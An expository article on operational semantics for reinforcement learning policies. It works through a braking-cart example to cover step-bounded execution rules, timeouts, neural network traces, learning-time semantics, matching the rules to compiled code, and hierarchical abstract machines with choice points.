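# Operational semantics for reinforcement learning policies: interpretability and bounded execution

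## What are a learned policy and an operational semantics?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. The agent learns a policy, which is the rule it uses to pick its next action from what it observes and remembers. An operational semantics, a concept from programming language theory, is a set of formal rules that define a program's meaning by the steps the program takes when it runs. Giving a learned policy an operational semantics means treating the policy as a program and writing down the rules of its execution. A person can then follow a run step by step and, if the rules also limit its length, know beforehand that it will end.

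No established theory is called "operational semantics for reinforcement learning policies". The ideas come from programming-language theory, work on policies organised in layers or written as programs, formal verification, studies of human readers, and, more recently, formal models of agents built on language models.

### The problem a policy solves

Researchers usually describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, transition probabilities that give the chance of each next state for every state and action, and a reward, which is a number the agent receives after each step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

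A small example is a cart that rolls along a track towards an obstacle five cells away. The state is the gap, in cells, and whether the cart is still moving. There are two actions, coasting and braking. Coasting brings the cart one cell closer. Braking stops it where it is with probability 0.9, but because the track is slippery, the cart slides one cell closer and keeps moving with probability 0.1. Stopping earns 10 points minus the number of cells left, so stopping closer to the obstacle earns more. Hitting the obstacle loses 50 points.

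As Kevin Murphy explains in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), dynamic programming can find the best policy for a small problem like this if the probabilities and rewards are known. Here that means working backwards from the obstacle. At a gap of one, braking is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−50) = 3.1 points on average, and coasting guarantees a crash. At a gap of two, braking is worth 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 3.1 = 7.51, and coasting is worth 3.1. At a gap of three, braking is worth about 7.05, and coasting is worth 7.51. The best policy therefore coasts down to a gap of two, brakes, and brakes again if the cart slides.

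Reinforcement learning is for the more common case in which the agent isn't given the probabilities, or there are too many states to list. During training, the agent tries actions, observes the rewards, and adjusts stored numbers, which may be table entries or neural network weights, so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely. Running a trained policy is simpler because the numbers stay fixed, and the policy just takes in an observation and outputs an action. An operational semantics of the policy describes how it runs, taking the numbers produced by training as given.

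One complete run, from a starting state to termination, is an episode. A policy may choose actions at random, in which case π(a|s) is the probability that it picks action a in state s. The probability of an episode is the probability of its starting state multiplied, for each step, by the probability that the policy picks the action taken and the probability that this action leads to the next state. For the cart under its best policy, the episode "coast three times, brake, stop" has probability 0.9. The episode in which the cart slides twice and crashes has probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so a crash does not prove that the policy is bad.

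### The function and the program

Textbooks define a policy as a function from states to actions, or to probabilities over actions. For the cart, this is a five-row table that lists what the cart does at each gap, but not how that action is computed. A lookup table, a few lines of code and a neural network with a million weights could all compute the same function, but they would be very different to inspect.

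Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), drew this distinction carefully. Their agent function maps everything the agent has perceived so far to an action, and it is "an entirely abstract entity". The agent program is what actually runs. It runs on an architecture M, which they define as a fixed interpreter that takes the program l, its internal state I and the current percept O, and returns a new internal state and an action:

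M(l, I, O) = (I′, A)

One application of M is one tick of the clock. A real machine executes only finitely many instructions in a tick, so the program may not have reached a decision when the tick ends. The action is then null or a repeat of the previous one. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a chess program that searches every position to the end of the game and picks the best move. Under tournament rules it loses on time, so the function it implements is not that of a perfect player. They call a function feasible on a given machine if some program for that machine produces the right output at the right moment, and they point out that far fewer functions are feasible than computable.

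Suppose the cart's program takes three ticks to compute that it should brake when the gap is two. The answer is correct, but by then the cart has hit the obstacle. Describing the policy as a function from states to actions does not capture this failure, because it omits computation time.

### Rules, steps and traces

Here is a two-line program for the cart:

```
margin := gap − 2;
if margin = 0 then brake := 1 else brake := 0
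```

The first line computes how far the cart is from its braking point, and the second sets a variable that controls the wheels. Describing exactly how these lines run requires a transition system. Plotkin's 1981 lecture notes, *A Structural Approach to Operational Semantics*, define this as a set of configurations together with a relation that links each configuration to those that can come next. For a simple language, a configuration pairs the part of the program still to run with the store, which holds the current values of the variables. A policy's configuration will also need the current observation and a step budget, a counter that falls with each step and forces a defined outcome at zero.

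Rules settle which transitions exist. The one for running two commands in sequence, in the case where the first finishes in a single step, looks like this, with c₀ and c₁ for commands and σ for a store:

```
      ⟨c₀, σ⟩ → σ′
─────────────────────────
⟨c₀; c₁, σ⟩ → ⟨c₁, σ′⟩
```

If what stands above the line holds, so does what stands below it. In words: if the first command finishes and leaves the store σ′, the whole program moves on to the second command with that store. Assignment has a rule (evaluate the right-hand side, then update the variable), and so does each branch of a conditional. Starting from a gap of five, these rules allow exactly one run:

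```
⟨margin := gap − 2; if … ,    gap 5, margin 0, brake 0⟩
→ ⟨if margin = 0 then … ,     gap 5, margin 3, brake 0⟩
→ ⟨brake := 0,                gap 5, margin 3, brake 0⟩
→                             gap 5, margin 3, brake 0
```

This sequence is a trace, and each arrow in it has its own small proof. The first arrow follows from the sequence rule, which uses the assignment rule, which in turn uses the fact that gap − 2 evaluates to 3 in that store. Plotkin pictured a run as a horizontal chain of events, each with a vertical explanation of "why and how it occurs". The proof explains a step only by giving the rule and values that permitted it, so it doesn't show why the program subtracts 2 rather than 3. That number came from comparing 7.51 with 7.05 before the program ran.

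If the cart brakes at a gap of two and slides, the program runs again with a gap of one and has to evaluate 1 − 2. Plotkin's language has only the natural numbers, so no rule applies, even though the program has not finished. He called such a configuration stuck. One run in ten reaches a gap of one, and the best policy's table has "brake" in the row for that gap. Plotkin's remedy was to add an error configuration and explicit rules that lead to it, so that no configuration in the language gets stuck. The rules expose the missing case in the cart's program without a crash, but someone still has to decide what the wheels do on an error.

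Rules like these, with one transition per step, are called small-step rules. Big-step rules relate a program and its starting store directly to the final result. For example, with a gap of five, the two lines above yield brake = 0. Lecturers at the University of Cambridge credit the big-step style to Robin Milner and Gilles Kahn and the small-step style to Plotkin. Big-step rules are often shorter and closer to how one would write an interpreter. According to the University of British Columbia's *Structural Operational Semantics* lecture notes, their weakness is that the relation is just a set of pairs of programs and results and "tells us nothing about the process of computation". Plain big-step rules give no result for the cart at a gap of one, and none for a program that loops forever. Small-step rules distinguish these two cases. They also allow steps to be counted, and the same notes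 define a function that returns the number of steps between two points of a run. In this vocabulary, Russell and Subramanian's M is a big-step description of a single tick.

The number of steps in an evaluation depends on the rules that define a step. Plotkin's notes compare two ways of evaluating (1 + (2 + 3)) + (4 + 5). An older style of abstract machine, which moves pieces of the expression between stacks, takes 13 transitions, of which only the four additions are of real interest. Plotkin's own rules take four transitions because the bookkeeping is moved into the proofs. Both methods are legitimate, but a limit of ten steps would stop the machine before it finished, while the evaluation under Plotkin's rules would complete. A step count is therefore meaningful only for a fixed set of rules, and converting it to seconds also requires knowing how long each step takes.

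Aceto, Fokkink and Verhoef (1999), in *Structural Operational Semantics*, trace the stepwise description of programs back to John McCarthy, and Plotkin (2004), in *The origins of structural operational semantics*, describes a development that began in the early 1970s and involved many people. Plotkin's contribution was to make the rules follow the grammar of the language, so that the behaviour of a compound command comes from the behaviour of its parts. He told Martin Cooper, in *The Lovelace Lecture 2019*, that people had previously written either "bits of English" or very complicated abstract machines, and could use neither to prove a program correct. He also meant the definitions to be concise and comprehensible, but admitted in the 1981 notes that this was "rather a pious hope than a statement of fact".

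The two other main ways to define what a program means are denotational and axiomatic semantics. Denotational semantics assigns each piece of a program a mathematical object, typically a function from inputs to outputs, much as the textbooks do for a policy. Axiomatic semantics defines a program by what one can prove about it, in statements such as "if the gap is at least two before these lines run, then brake is 0 or 1 afterwards".

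The vocabularies of the two fields already overlap. Murphy draws a small Markov decision process as a finite state machine, and finite automata are Plotkin's first example of a transition system. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Automata-encoded Objectives* (2022) defines an episode as a trace in the decision process. That trace lists states of the world, such as a gap of five, then four, then three. The program's trace is at a different level, listing the configurations within a single decision, and the cart's program takes three steps for each cell the cart moves. A full record of a run would have to interleave the two traces, but most reinforcement learning systems log only the states of the world.

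### Reading a policy, and answering for it

"Interpretable" has many meanings in machine learning. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton separated transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else one can learn from a trained model. He divided transparency into simulatability, which applies to the whole model, and the intelligibility of its individual parts and of its training algorithm. Simulatability fits an operational semantics best because it concerns how easily a person can work out by hand what the model will do on a given input. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) adds that the person should be able to inspect the entire model at once, and the two-line cart program easily meets both conditions.

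Simulatability depends more on a model's size than on its type. In *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2021) note that a very deep decision tree may fail the test and a neural network with a handful of hidden nodes may pass it. Writing a policy as a program is therefore not enough to make it readable, since a program can run to ten thousand lines. They also doubt that the test is very useful for a whole reinforcement learning system, where the inputs, the model of the world and the reward would all have to be simple too, and they prefer to apply it to one component at a time. For example, the cart's two-line program reads a gap measured in cells. If a second network had to estimate that gap from a camera image, the program would be as readable as before, but the cart's behaviour would be harder to understand.

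A model that a person can read differs from an explanation added afterwards. Glanois and colleagues treat interpretability as a passive quality of the model itself, and explainability as something an outside method supplies, usually through a proxy. If a second system observes the first and generates the sentence "the cart braked because the obstacle was near", that sentence may or may not describe correctly what happened inside the first. A trace under the rules records the steps correctly, provided that the machine really follows those rules and the log is complete. Lipton warns that the division is not absolute. Experiments are needed to show whether people understand a policy by stepping through it.

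Accountability means that a person or organisation, such as the cart's developer or operator, must answer to someone for what a policy did. That someone can demand an account, check it against evidence and impose consequences. The policy itself is never accountable. Glanois and colleagues list accountability among the legal reasons for wanting readable policies and hold that only more transparent systems can secure it, but they give little argument for this. Even a perfect trace of the crash that happens one time in a hundred would not establish who accepted a one per cent risk, or whether they should have.

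Joining these pieces raises three questions. The first is what the rules are, when much of what a policy has learned sits in network weights that no grammar describes. The second is what bounds the rules, so that every run ends in a defined way and soon enough to be useful. The third is whether only the engineer who wrote the rules can use the record, or whether an investigator, a court or the person the cart ran into can use it too.

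## What would the execution rules of a policy look like?

The rules for running a policy need a grammar that fixes which programs count as policies, a configuration that holds everything relevant to the next step, and a rule for every situation the program can reach. For a small policy, all of this fits on a page. The cart in this section differs slightly from the earlier one. It is d whole cells from an obstacle, it has two speeds, and for now its brakes always work. Its policy is:

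```
if d > 3 then FAST
else if d > 1 then SLOW
else STOP
```

FAST moves the cart two cells closer, SLOW moves it one cell closer, and STOP ends the run.

### The rules in full

The grammar has three lines:

```
action    a ::= FAST | SLOW | STOP
test      b ::= d > n                  (n is a whole number)
program   P ::= a | if b then P else P
```

A program is therefore either a single action or a test that selects one of two smaller programs. A configuration ⟨P, d, m, k⟩ holds the part of the program still to run, the observed distance, the memory and the step budget. This cart remembers nothing yet, so its memory is a dash. Four rules cover every case:

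```
TRUE      ⟨if b then P else Q, d, m, k+1⟩ → ⟨P, d, m, k⟩    if b is true of d
FALSE     ⟨if b then P else Q, d, m, k+1⟩ → ⟨Q, d, m, k⟩    if b is false of d
ACT       ⟨a, d, m, k+1⟩                  → issue a
TIMEOUT   ⟨P, d, m, 0⟩                    → issue the default action
```

The "k+1" on the left means that the first three rules apply only when at least one step remains, and each rule uses one step.

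Exactly one rule applies to any configuration. If the budget is zero, TIMEOUT applies. Otherwise, ACT applies if the program is an action, and if it is a test, the rule depends on whether the test is true of d. No configuration can therefore get stuck, and the rules are deterministic, meaning that no configuration has two possible successors. Plotkin proved determinism for the rules of a small expression language by structural induction, which means proving a property for the smallest phrases and then for each larger phrase on the assumption that its parts have it. The same method gives the length of a decision: an action takes one step, and a test takes one more than the branch it selects, so no decision by this program takes more than three steps.

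Here is the run from d = 6, with a budget of three steps for each decision:

```
d = 6   ⟨if d > 3 …, 6, –, 3⟩ → ⟨FAST, 6, –, 2⟩ → FAST              2 steps

d = 4   ⟨if d > 3 …, 4, –, 3⟩ → ⟨FAST, 4, –, 2⟩ → FAST              2 steps

d = 2   ⟨if d > 3 …, 2, –, 3⟩ → ⟨if d > 1 …, 2, –, 2⟩
                              → ⟨SLOW, 2, –, 1⟩ → SLOW              3 steps

d = 1   ⟨if d > 3 …, 1, –, 3⟩ → ⟨if d > 1 …, 1, –, 2⟩
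                              → ⟨STOP, 1, –, 1⟩ → STOP              3 steps
```

The run takes ten steps in total. Decisions take the most steps near the obstacle, because the program tests for long distances first. A programmer could reverse the order and write "if d > 1 then (if d > 3 then FAST else SLOW) else STOP". That program computes the same function and takes 11 steps over the same run, but it decides to stop in two steps instead of three.

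### When the budget runs out

Suppose the cart's processor has time for only two steps per decision. Nothing changes at distances of six and four. At a distance of two, the run goes like this:

```
⟨if d > 3 …, 2, –, 2⟩ → ⟨if d > 1 …, 2, –, 1⟩ → ⟨SLOW, 2, –, 0⟩
```

The program has used both steps on tests. It has selected SLOW but not issued it, so TIMEOUT applies and the outcome depends on the default. If the default is STOP, the cart halts one cell earlier than intended. If the default is to repeat the previous action, one of the two options Russell and Subramanian allow for an unfinished decision, the cart goes FAST again and hits the obstacle. The formalism doesn't determine which default is right. To choose STOP, a designer has to know that a stationary cart is safe, which would not be true of an aircraft in flight.

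Some policies already contain a default for a different purpose. *BASIL* (2025) describes a system that evolves policies as short lists of condition-action rules, with a fallback rule that gives the action to take when none of the conditions hold. This rule doesn't help when a decision is cut off partway, because the program may not reach it.

Programming-language researchers also use step counters, mostly to help with proofs. A proof assistant, software that checks mathematical proofs, generally accepts a recursive definition only if it is certain to terminate, but an interpreter for a language with loops may run forever. Adding a step counter, or clock, guarantees that the interpreter stops. *A Comparison of Big-step Semantics Definition Styles* (2020) presents a clocked interpreter with three possible results: correct termination, failure and timeout. *Clocked Definitions in HOL* (2018)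 puts the clock in the program's state, much as the cart's configuration does, and points out that a clock that decreases on every call can be made to match the length of the small-step trace. A proof can accept timeout as a result, but the cart needs an action, so the TIMEOUT rule must supply one.

The small-step record is also more informative here than a bare timeout, because an investigator could see that SLOW was next and that the program ran out of steps just before making the intended choice. An extended form of big-step rules can record this too. In *Big-Stop Semantics*, Kahn, Hoffmann and Li (2025) add rules that let an evaluation halt at any point and return whatever part of the program remains. They prove that the extended relation agrees exactly with sequences of small steps. They allow a halt anywhere in order to reason about every possible beginning of a run, whereas the cart's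 program halts after a fixed number of steps, with physical consequences.

The counter must count each step as it happens. *Highly Incremental* (Schröer and Katoen, 2026) shows that if a program instead adds up its steps in a variable and outputs the total only when it finishes, an endless loop never outputs a total, so its measured step count is zero.

A designer must also decide which steps count toward the execution bound. *Implementing Hybrid Semantics* (2020) gives rules for programs that mix ordinary commands with continuous physical motion, and its configurations include the time remaining. Testing a condition leaves that time unchanged, while motion uses it up. The cart's rules do the reverse, counting tests but not motion. A full account of a cart with a slow processor would need to count both. Plotkin used the same idea in a 1981 exercise, which asked readers to add components to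 a configuration to measure time and space.

### The cart and the track together

The four rules end when the program issues an action, so the run also needs rules for the track to reach the next decision. FAST reduces d by two, SLOW reduces it by one, and STOP leaves d unchanged and ends the run. A joint configuration pairs the policy's configuration with the state of the track. The policy takes steps until it issues an action, the track takes one step in response, and the policy starts again with its full program, a new observation and a fresh budget. Plotkin's labelled transitions, in which the arrow carries the name of an action, can express this interaction. The track receives only the label, such as FAST, and the tests that led to it are internal to the program.

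These pairs form a Markov chain because the probabilities of the next pair depend only on the current one. The policy's configuration contains everything that determines its next step, and the track's movement depends only on d and the action.

Looking only at the moments when a decision begins gives a smaller chain, whose states are just distances. Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, writes its transition probabilities as follows, for a policy π without memory and an observation function O:

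Tr(s, s′) = Tr(s, π(O(s)), s′)

The left side is the chain's probability of moving from s to s′. The right side is the decision process's probability of the same move under the action that the policy picks in s. The policy is needed because the decision process doesn't specify which action is taken.

With reliable brakes, every probability is 1 and the chain from six is 6, 4, 2, 1, stopped. On the slippery track from the earlier example, braking fails with probability 0.1 and the cart slides one cell. From any starting distance of one or more, the same cart reaches a distance of one and brakes there. It then stops with probability 0.9 and hits the obstacle with probability 0.1. The earlier policy, which braked at a distance of two, crashed with probability 0.01. The cart's program and its trace up to the first STOP are identical on both tracks, so reading them would not reveal the risk.

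Fixing the policy also keeps the chain small. From six, this cart never visits five or three unless something goes wrong. Gross uses a tool that builds only the states a trained policy can reach. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) compares this approach with analysing the whole decision process, which involves more states and gives only bounds on what any policy could do. For the slippery cart at six, those bounds are too wide to be useful, because a policy that brakes immediately and keeps braking crashes once in a million runs, while one that always goes FAST crashes every time.

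How much of the joint configuration to keep depends on the question we want to answer. *A framework to measure the robustness of programs in the unpredictable environment* (2021) also combines a program with its environment to obtain a Markov process, but then tracks only the data they change. That is enough to measure how much a disturbance changes the system's behavior. To explain why the cart slowed down, we also need the program's own steps.

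### Random choice and memory

Many learned policies choose at random. Schröer and Katoen use a grammar with the construct {P} [p] {Q}, which runs P with probability p and Q otherwise, and their transitions carry probabilities. If the cart's program had {FAST} [0.5] {SLOW} in place of FAST, the decision at six would include this step:

```
⟨{FAST} [0.5] {SLOW}, 6, –, 2⟩ → ⟨FAST, 6, –, 1⟩    with probability 0.5
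                               → ⟨SLOW, 6, –, 1⟩    with probability 0.5
```

The cart would then reach four or five with equal probability. A trace of this program has to record the result of each random draw, because the rules specify only the probabilities.

Existing languages for reinforcement learning have similar constructs. *RLang* (Rodriguez-Sanchez, Spiegel and colleagues, 2023) defines a language for giving prior knowledge to a learning agent. The language has if-else policies much like the cart's and random ones, such as a policy that moves in each of four directions with probability 0.25. A program need not cover every state, and a query about an uncovered state returns an explicit "unknown".

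Random choice also adds new ways for a program to get stuck. *A Specification Logic for Programs in the Probabilistic Guarded Command Language* (2022) lets a program calculate its own probabilities, and no rule applies if the result falls outside the range from 0 to 1. A cart that goes FAST with probability d/10 would work when d is 6 but get stuck when d is 12.

Random choice inside a loop makes the length of the run random. Schröer and Katoen compare two programs that retry a database call until it succeeds. Each call takes a second in both programs. In the first, a call succeeds half the time. The second spends half a second setting up a cache, and then each call succeeds two times in three. Both programs take two seconds on average, but the variances are 2 and 0.75. After four seconds, one run in 16 of the first program is still going, compared with one in 27 of the second. A designer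 who knew only the average would not know how often a four-second limit would cut the program off.

For memory, Liventsev, Härmä and Petković (2021), in *Neurogenetic Programming Framework for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, define an interpreter as a pair of functions. Given a program c, a memory m and an observation o, one decision is:

```
m′ = μ(c, m, o)      update the memory
a  = α(c, m′)        choose the action
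```

The agent then collects its reward, the environment changes state, and the cycle repeats until the episode ends. The action function α does not receive the observation, so anything the program reacts to must first be stored in memory. Together the two functions do the same job as Russell and Subramanian's M, and like M they leave out the intermediate computation, which small-step rules can describe. *Operational methods in semantics* (2025) derives a big-step relation from small-step rules by repeating the steps until a final result appears. Doing this for a policy yields the action and the new memory.

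Suppose the cart must never go FAST twice in a row, to reduce wear. Its memory now holds the latest distance and a flag that is 1 if the last action was FAST. (μ can set the flag by applying α to the old memory, which gives the last action.) Starting from six with the flag at 0, the cart goes FAST to four, has to go SLOW to three, and continues to two and one. A cart that starts at four with the flag at 0 goes FAST to two. Because two carts at distance four can now behave differently, the distances alone no longer form a Markov chain, but the pairs of distance and flag do.

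*Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (2025) describes the general case, in which a policy that depends on history gives a chain whose states are entire histories. The set of histories grows with every move. *Control of Probabilistic Systems under Dynamic, Partially Known Environments* (2012) describes the more manageable case of a policy with finite memory, which picks its action from its current "mode" and the current state. The cart's flag is a mode, and with six distances there are at most 12 combinations of mode and distance.

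Two programs can have the same α and μ and still run differently. Liventsev and colleagues found that their generated programs often contained code that could never run, or that changed something and then changed it back. They added a pruning operation that removes such code without altering α or μ. Small-step rules distinguish the pruned program from the original because the pruned program has a shorter trace, and under a tight budget it might be the only one to finish.

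### The same treatment for a neural network

Consider a policy network with eight inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units each, and four outputs, one for each action. Every unit multiplies each of its inputs by a stored weight, then adds up the products and a constant. The hidden units replace a negative total with zero. The policy takes the action with the largest output. One decision requires this many multiplications:

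| Layer | Multiplications |
|---|---|
| Inputs to first hidden layer | 8 × 64 = 512 |
| First to second hidden layer | 64 × 64 = 4,096 |
| Second hidden layer to outputs | 64 × 4 = 256 |
| Total | 4,864 |

Small-step rules for this are easy to write. The configuration holds the current layer, the current unit j, the position i in that unit's list of inputs, the running total t, the values already computed and the step budget. The main rule, with the values and the layer left out, is:

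```
⟨j, i, t, k+1⟩ → ⟨j, i+1, t + wⱼᵢ · xᵢ, k⟩
```

A few more rules add the constant, move on to the next unit or layer, and pick the largest output. If only multiplications count as steps, every decision takes exactly 4,864 steps, whatever the input. Like the cart's policy, this one has exact, deterministic rules, cannot loop, and produces a complete trace.

The network's trace is much longer, however. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which develops readable policies for scheduling, estimates the computation for a network's decision as the sum of the products of adjacent layer widths, as in the table. For a program of depth d that reads k features, the computation grows with d × k, which gives 48 for a program of depth six over the same eight inputs. These are orders of growth and not exact counts, but the network's figure is about a hundred times larger.

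Length is not the main trouble. One line of the network's trace might be:

```
layer 2, unit 17, input 40:   0.31 + (−0.82 × 0.45) = −0.059
```

The line is correct, and so are the other 4,863, but none of them explains why the policy chose the third action. The line is about unit 17, and nobody knows what unit 17 stands for. Leaving out one product would usually change a total only slightly and leave the action the same. In the cart's trace, by contrast, the line "d > 3 is false" is about a distance that anyone could check with a tape measure, and it rules out FAST. Gross writes that the internal complexity of networks hides the reasoning behind each decision. Every number can be inspected, but the network's trace lacks a description in terms that an engineer could use as a reason.

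Changing the size of the steps does not fix this. If each layer counts as one step, the trace has three lines, two of which are lists of 64 numbers. If the whole network counts as one step, it becomes a black box, or oracle, and the trace shows only an observation and an action. Plotkin's advice to choose steps of the right size is good, but it assumes that steps of some size will mean something to the reader.

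That can be true of a network. Here is one with two hidden units:

```
h₁ = 1 if d > 3, otherwise 0
h₂ = 1 if d > 1, otherwise 0
cells to move = h₁ + h₂
```

It computes the same function as the cart's program and is just as easy to follow. Liventsev and colleagues show programs in a language called BF++ that look like `ae>>>>34+`. These have precise execution rules, but most people would learn little from watching one run. Whether a trace explains anything depends on what counts as a step and on whether we know what its quantities mean, which the rules alone cannot establish. If experiments established that unit 17 was active exactly when an obstacle was close, the network's trace would become more useful even though its rules hadn't changed.

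### Running a policy and learning one

The rules so far assume that the policy is fixed. A learning algorithm changes the policy's thresholds or weights, so the algorithm's configuration must include the policy as a component that a step can rewrite.

*On the convergence of cycle detection for navigational reinforcement learning* (Ameloot and Van den Bussche, 2015) gives an operational semantics for a very simple learner. A configuration is (q, π, w), where q is the current state, π is a table giving one action for each state, and w is the set of states visited since the last reward. If q is not in w, the agent takes the action in the table. If q is in w, the agent has completed a cycle without a reward, so it may take any action, and it writes that action into the table. In both cases it adds q to w, and it empties w when it receives a reward.

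In their three-state example, the agent starts in state 1 and can earn a reward in state 3. In state 1, action a leads either back to 1 or to 3, and action b leads to 2. In state 2, action b leads to 3. Suppose the table starts with a for state 1 and b for state 2. (The table's entry for state 3 doesn't matter, because both actions earn the reward there.) One possible run is:

```
(1, {1: a, 2: b}, {})        follow the table; a happens to lead back to 1
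→ (1, {1: a, 2: b}, {1})     state 1 again, so any action may follow; the agent tries b
→ (2, {1: b, 2: b}, {1})     follow the table
→ (3, {1: b, 2: b}, {1, 2})  any action now earns the reward
```

The policy changed at the second arrow, and from then on the agent goes from 1 to 2 to 3 without circling. Ameloot and Van den Bussche prove that the table eventually stops changing on every task they call reducible, which roughly means that every state has an action guaranteed to bring the agent closer to a reward. The proof assumes that if the agent returns to the same policy-changing configuration infinitely often, it tries every option there infinitely often. The theorem gives no bound on the number of steps learning takes.

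There are far more configurations when they include the policy. This example has three with a fixed table, one per state, but up to 3 × 8 × 8 = 192 with learning, because there are eight possible tables and eight possible sets of visited states. The network above has 4,864 weights and 132 constants, and a single learning step can change all of them.

In return, a trace of learning shows where the policy came from, which a trace of running does not. It might show when the cart's threshold became 3 and what happened just before. That history may still be a poor justification. In the example, state 1 has the entry b because the agent returned to state 1 and then happened to try b.

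If a system keeps learning after deployment, the rules for a fixed policy describe it only between updates. A record of its decisions would have to identify which version of the policy made each one.

### Matching the rules to the deployed code

The rules above describe a program on paper. Before using them to describe a real cart, someone has to show that the machine is loaded with the program or weights they cover, and that for every observation, starting memory and budget, its code produces the same action and final memory as the rules.

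The budget makes it harder to ensure that compiled code matches the rules. A compiler might turn the cart's program into a lookup table that finds any action in one step. With a large enough budget, the table and the program always agree. With a budget of two, the program times out under the rules at a distance of two, but the compiled code issues SLOW. Anyone relying on the trace therefore needs a closer correspondence, in which each configuration matches some machine state, each rule matches one or more machine steps, and the code's counter falls whenever the budget in the rules does.

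Compiler researchers call the general problem semantic preservation. Kahn and colleagues prove it for a small functional language running on an abstract machine with an explicit stack, and check the proof in the proof assistant Agda. Even though the compiler in this simple case leaves the program unchanged, they describe matching the intermediate states as inconvenient, because the machine takes extra steps to move pieces of the program on and off its stack. Proofs that use big-step rules avoid this difficulty because they compare only final results, and Kahn and colleagues extend the rules so that such proofs also cover runs that never end. But a proof about results alone would not show that a log of the intermediate steps is accurate.

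Rules and code can also differ in their arithmetic. The cart's whole numbers behave the same way on paper and in a processor, but a network's rules usually assume exact real numbers, while processors round. Adding the same 64 products in a different order can change the last digits of the total, which can change the action if two outputs are almost equal. The rules therefore have to specify the rounding and the order of the additions. Both also matter for replaying a run exactly on real hardware.

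One way to avoid a mismatch between the rules and the code is to define the rules as whatever the code does. *Harness Policy Distillation* (2026) does this for agents that run inside a harness, which is software that interprets the agent's actions, checks permissions and runs tools. The configuration includes the remaining budget, and the harness's code supplies the transition probabilities. However, a bug in the part that stops the agent then becomes part of the definition, and anyone who wants to know the rules has to read the code. The cart's four rules are useful partly because an engineer can call the code wrong when it violates them.

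Code that matches the rules perfectly can still act on a wrong sensor reading. In the bridge-maintenance problem that Gross studies, the policy acts on condition ratings from 0 to 9, and the model assumes that the ratings are accurate, although trained inspectors can differ by several points on the same component. The cart's rules also take d as given. If the sensor reads four when the obstacle is two cells away, the code will correctly apply TRUE and ACT, issue FAST, and drive the cart into the obstacle. The trace will accurately record a run with d = 4, so finding the fault will require a separate measurement of the cart's actual position.

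## Which formal languages let a program leave choices for learning to fill?

The cart's program contains two numbers, 3 and 1, that somebody had to pick. A programmer may be certain that the cart should stop at a distance of one, but not know whether going FAST at a distance of five is worthwhile. Several formal languages let the programmer write the parts they are certain of and mark the rest as open for learning to fill. This approach falls between writing the whole program by hand and learning all of it.

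For the cart, the grammar needs one more construct:

```
if d > 3 then choose(FAST, SLOW)
else if d > 1 then SLOW
else STOP
```

It also needs one more rule:

```
CHOOSE    ⟨choose(P, Q), d, m, k+1⟩ → ⟨P, d, m, k⟩  or  ⟨Q, d, m, k⟩
```

The rules are no longer deterministic, because a configuration that begins with "choose" has two possible successors. Such a place is called a choice point. Languages with choice points differ mainly in what determines the choice, which may be a table of learned values, a planner, a mathematical maximum or code that the programmer supplies.

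### Machines with choice states

Hierarchical abstract machines, or HAMs, come from Parr and Russell's *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines* (1997). A HAM is a collection of finite state machines that can call one another. It has four types of state:

- An action state performs an action in the environment.
- A call state runs another machine as a subroutine.
- A choice state has several possible successors and leaves the selection open.
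- A stop state ends the current machine and returns control to its caller.

After an action or a call, the next machine state depends on the current one, features of the environment, and possibly chance.

Parr and Russell tested the idea on a maze of about 3,600 states. A robot travels from the top left corner to a goal along hallways with obstacles in them, and one move in five goes sideways by accident. Their HAM has three levels. The top machine chooses a compass direction and regains control at every intersection or corner. The middle level has one machine per direction, which moves the robot along the hallway and, at an obstacle, chooses among four ways of getting past, two that back away and two that follow the wall. The bottom level carries these out with single moves. The program leaves open which way to use at each obstacle. Following the wall fails at obstacles that are concave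 in the direction of travel, while backing away always works in this maze but can waste time.

To find the best choices, Parr and Russell combine the machine H and the environment M into another Markov decision process, H ∘ M. Its states are pairs of a machine state and an environment state. At an action state, both halves of the pair change and the agent earns the environment's usual reward. At a choice state, the available "actions" are the possible next machine states. Taking one changes only the machine's half and earns nothing. The optimal policy for H ∘ M performs the same actions as the best policy for M that the machine allows.

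Leaving the budget aside, the part of the cart's program still to run can take six forms: the whole program, the choice, the second test and the three actions. With six distances, that makes 36 pairs of remaining program and distance, and a cart starting at distance six can reach 21 of them. Only three of these are choice points, at distances of six, five and four. In the other 18, the rules permit exactly one next step, so no learned value is needed.

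Parr and Russell's main theorem generalizes this by showing that one can delete every pair that is not a choice point, and the optimal policy of the smaller process will still correspond to the best policy the machine allows. Each move in the smaller process goes from one choice point to the next and includes all the reward earned on the way. Because these moves take different amounts of time, the smaller process is called a semi-Markov decision process.

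Suppose the reward is −3 for each FAST, −2 for each SLOW and 0 for stopping. If the cart chooses FAST at four, the program then moves it SLOW from two to one and stops it, for a total of −5. If it chooses SLOW at four, it passes through three, two and one, for a total of −6. A single number for each option thus covers all the steps that follow the choice. At five, both options total −7. At six, FAST leads to the choice at four, for a total of −3 − 5 = −8, and SLOW leads to the choice at five, for a total of −2 − 7 = −9.

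The best policy that a machine allows can be worse than the best policy overall. From five, the best trip is FAST to three and then FAST to one, for a return of −6. This program does not permit FAST at three, so learning cannot find that trip.

Parr and Russell also give a learning algorithm, HAMQ-learning, that finds the numbers from experience without building the combined process or knowing its probabilities. It keeps a table Q with one entry for each choice point c and option a. Between choice points, it adds up the reward r and multiplies up the discount β. (Discounting makes later rewards count for slightly less.) When the agent reaches the next choice point c′, the algorithm corrects the entry for the previous choice:

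Q(c, a) ← Q(c, a) + α [ r + β · maxᵤ Q(c′, u) − Q(c, a) ]

The number α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. For FAST at four, the cart's run ends before another choice point, so the term with the maximum is zero. With α = 0.5, the entry starts at 0, becomes −2.5 after one run and −3.75 after two, and approaches −5. Parr and Russell prove that the algorithm converges to the optimal choice at every choice point with probability 1, under suitable conditions on how the agent explores and how α shrinks.

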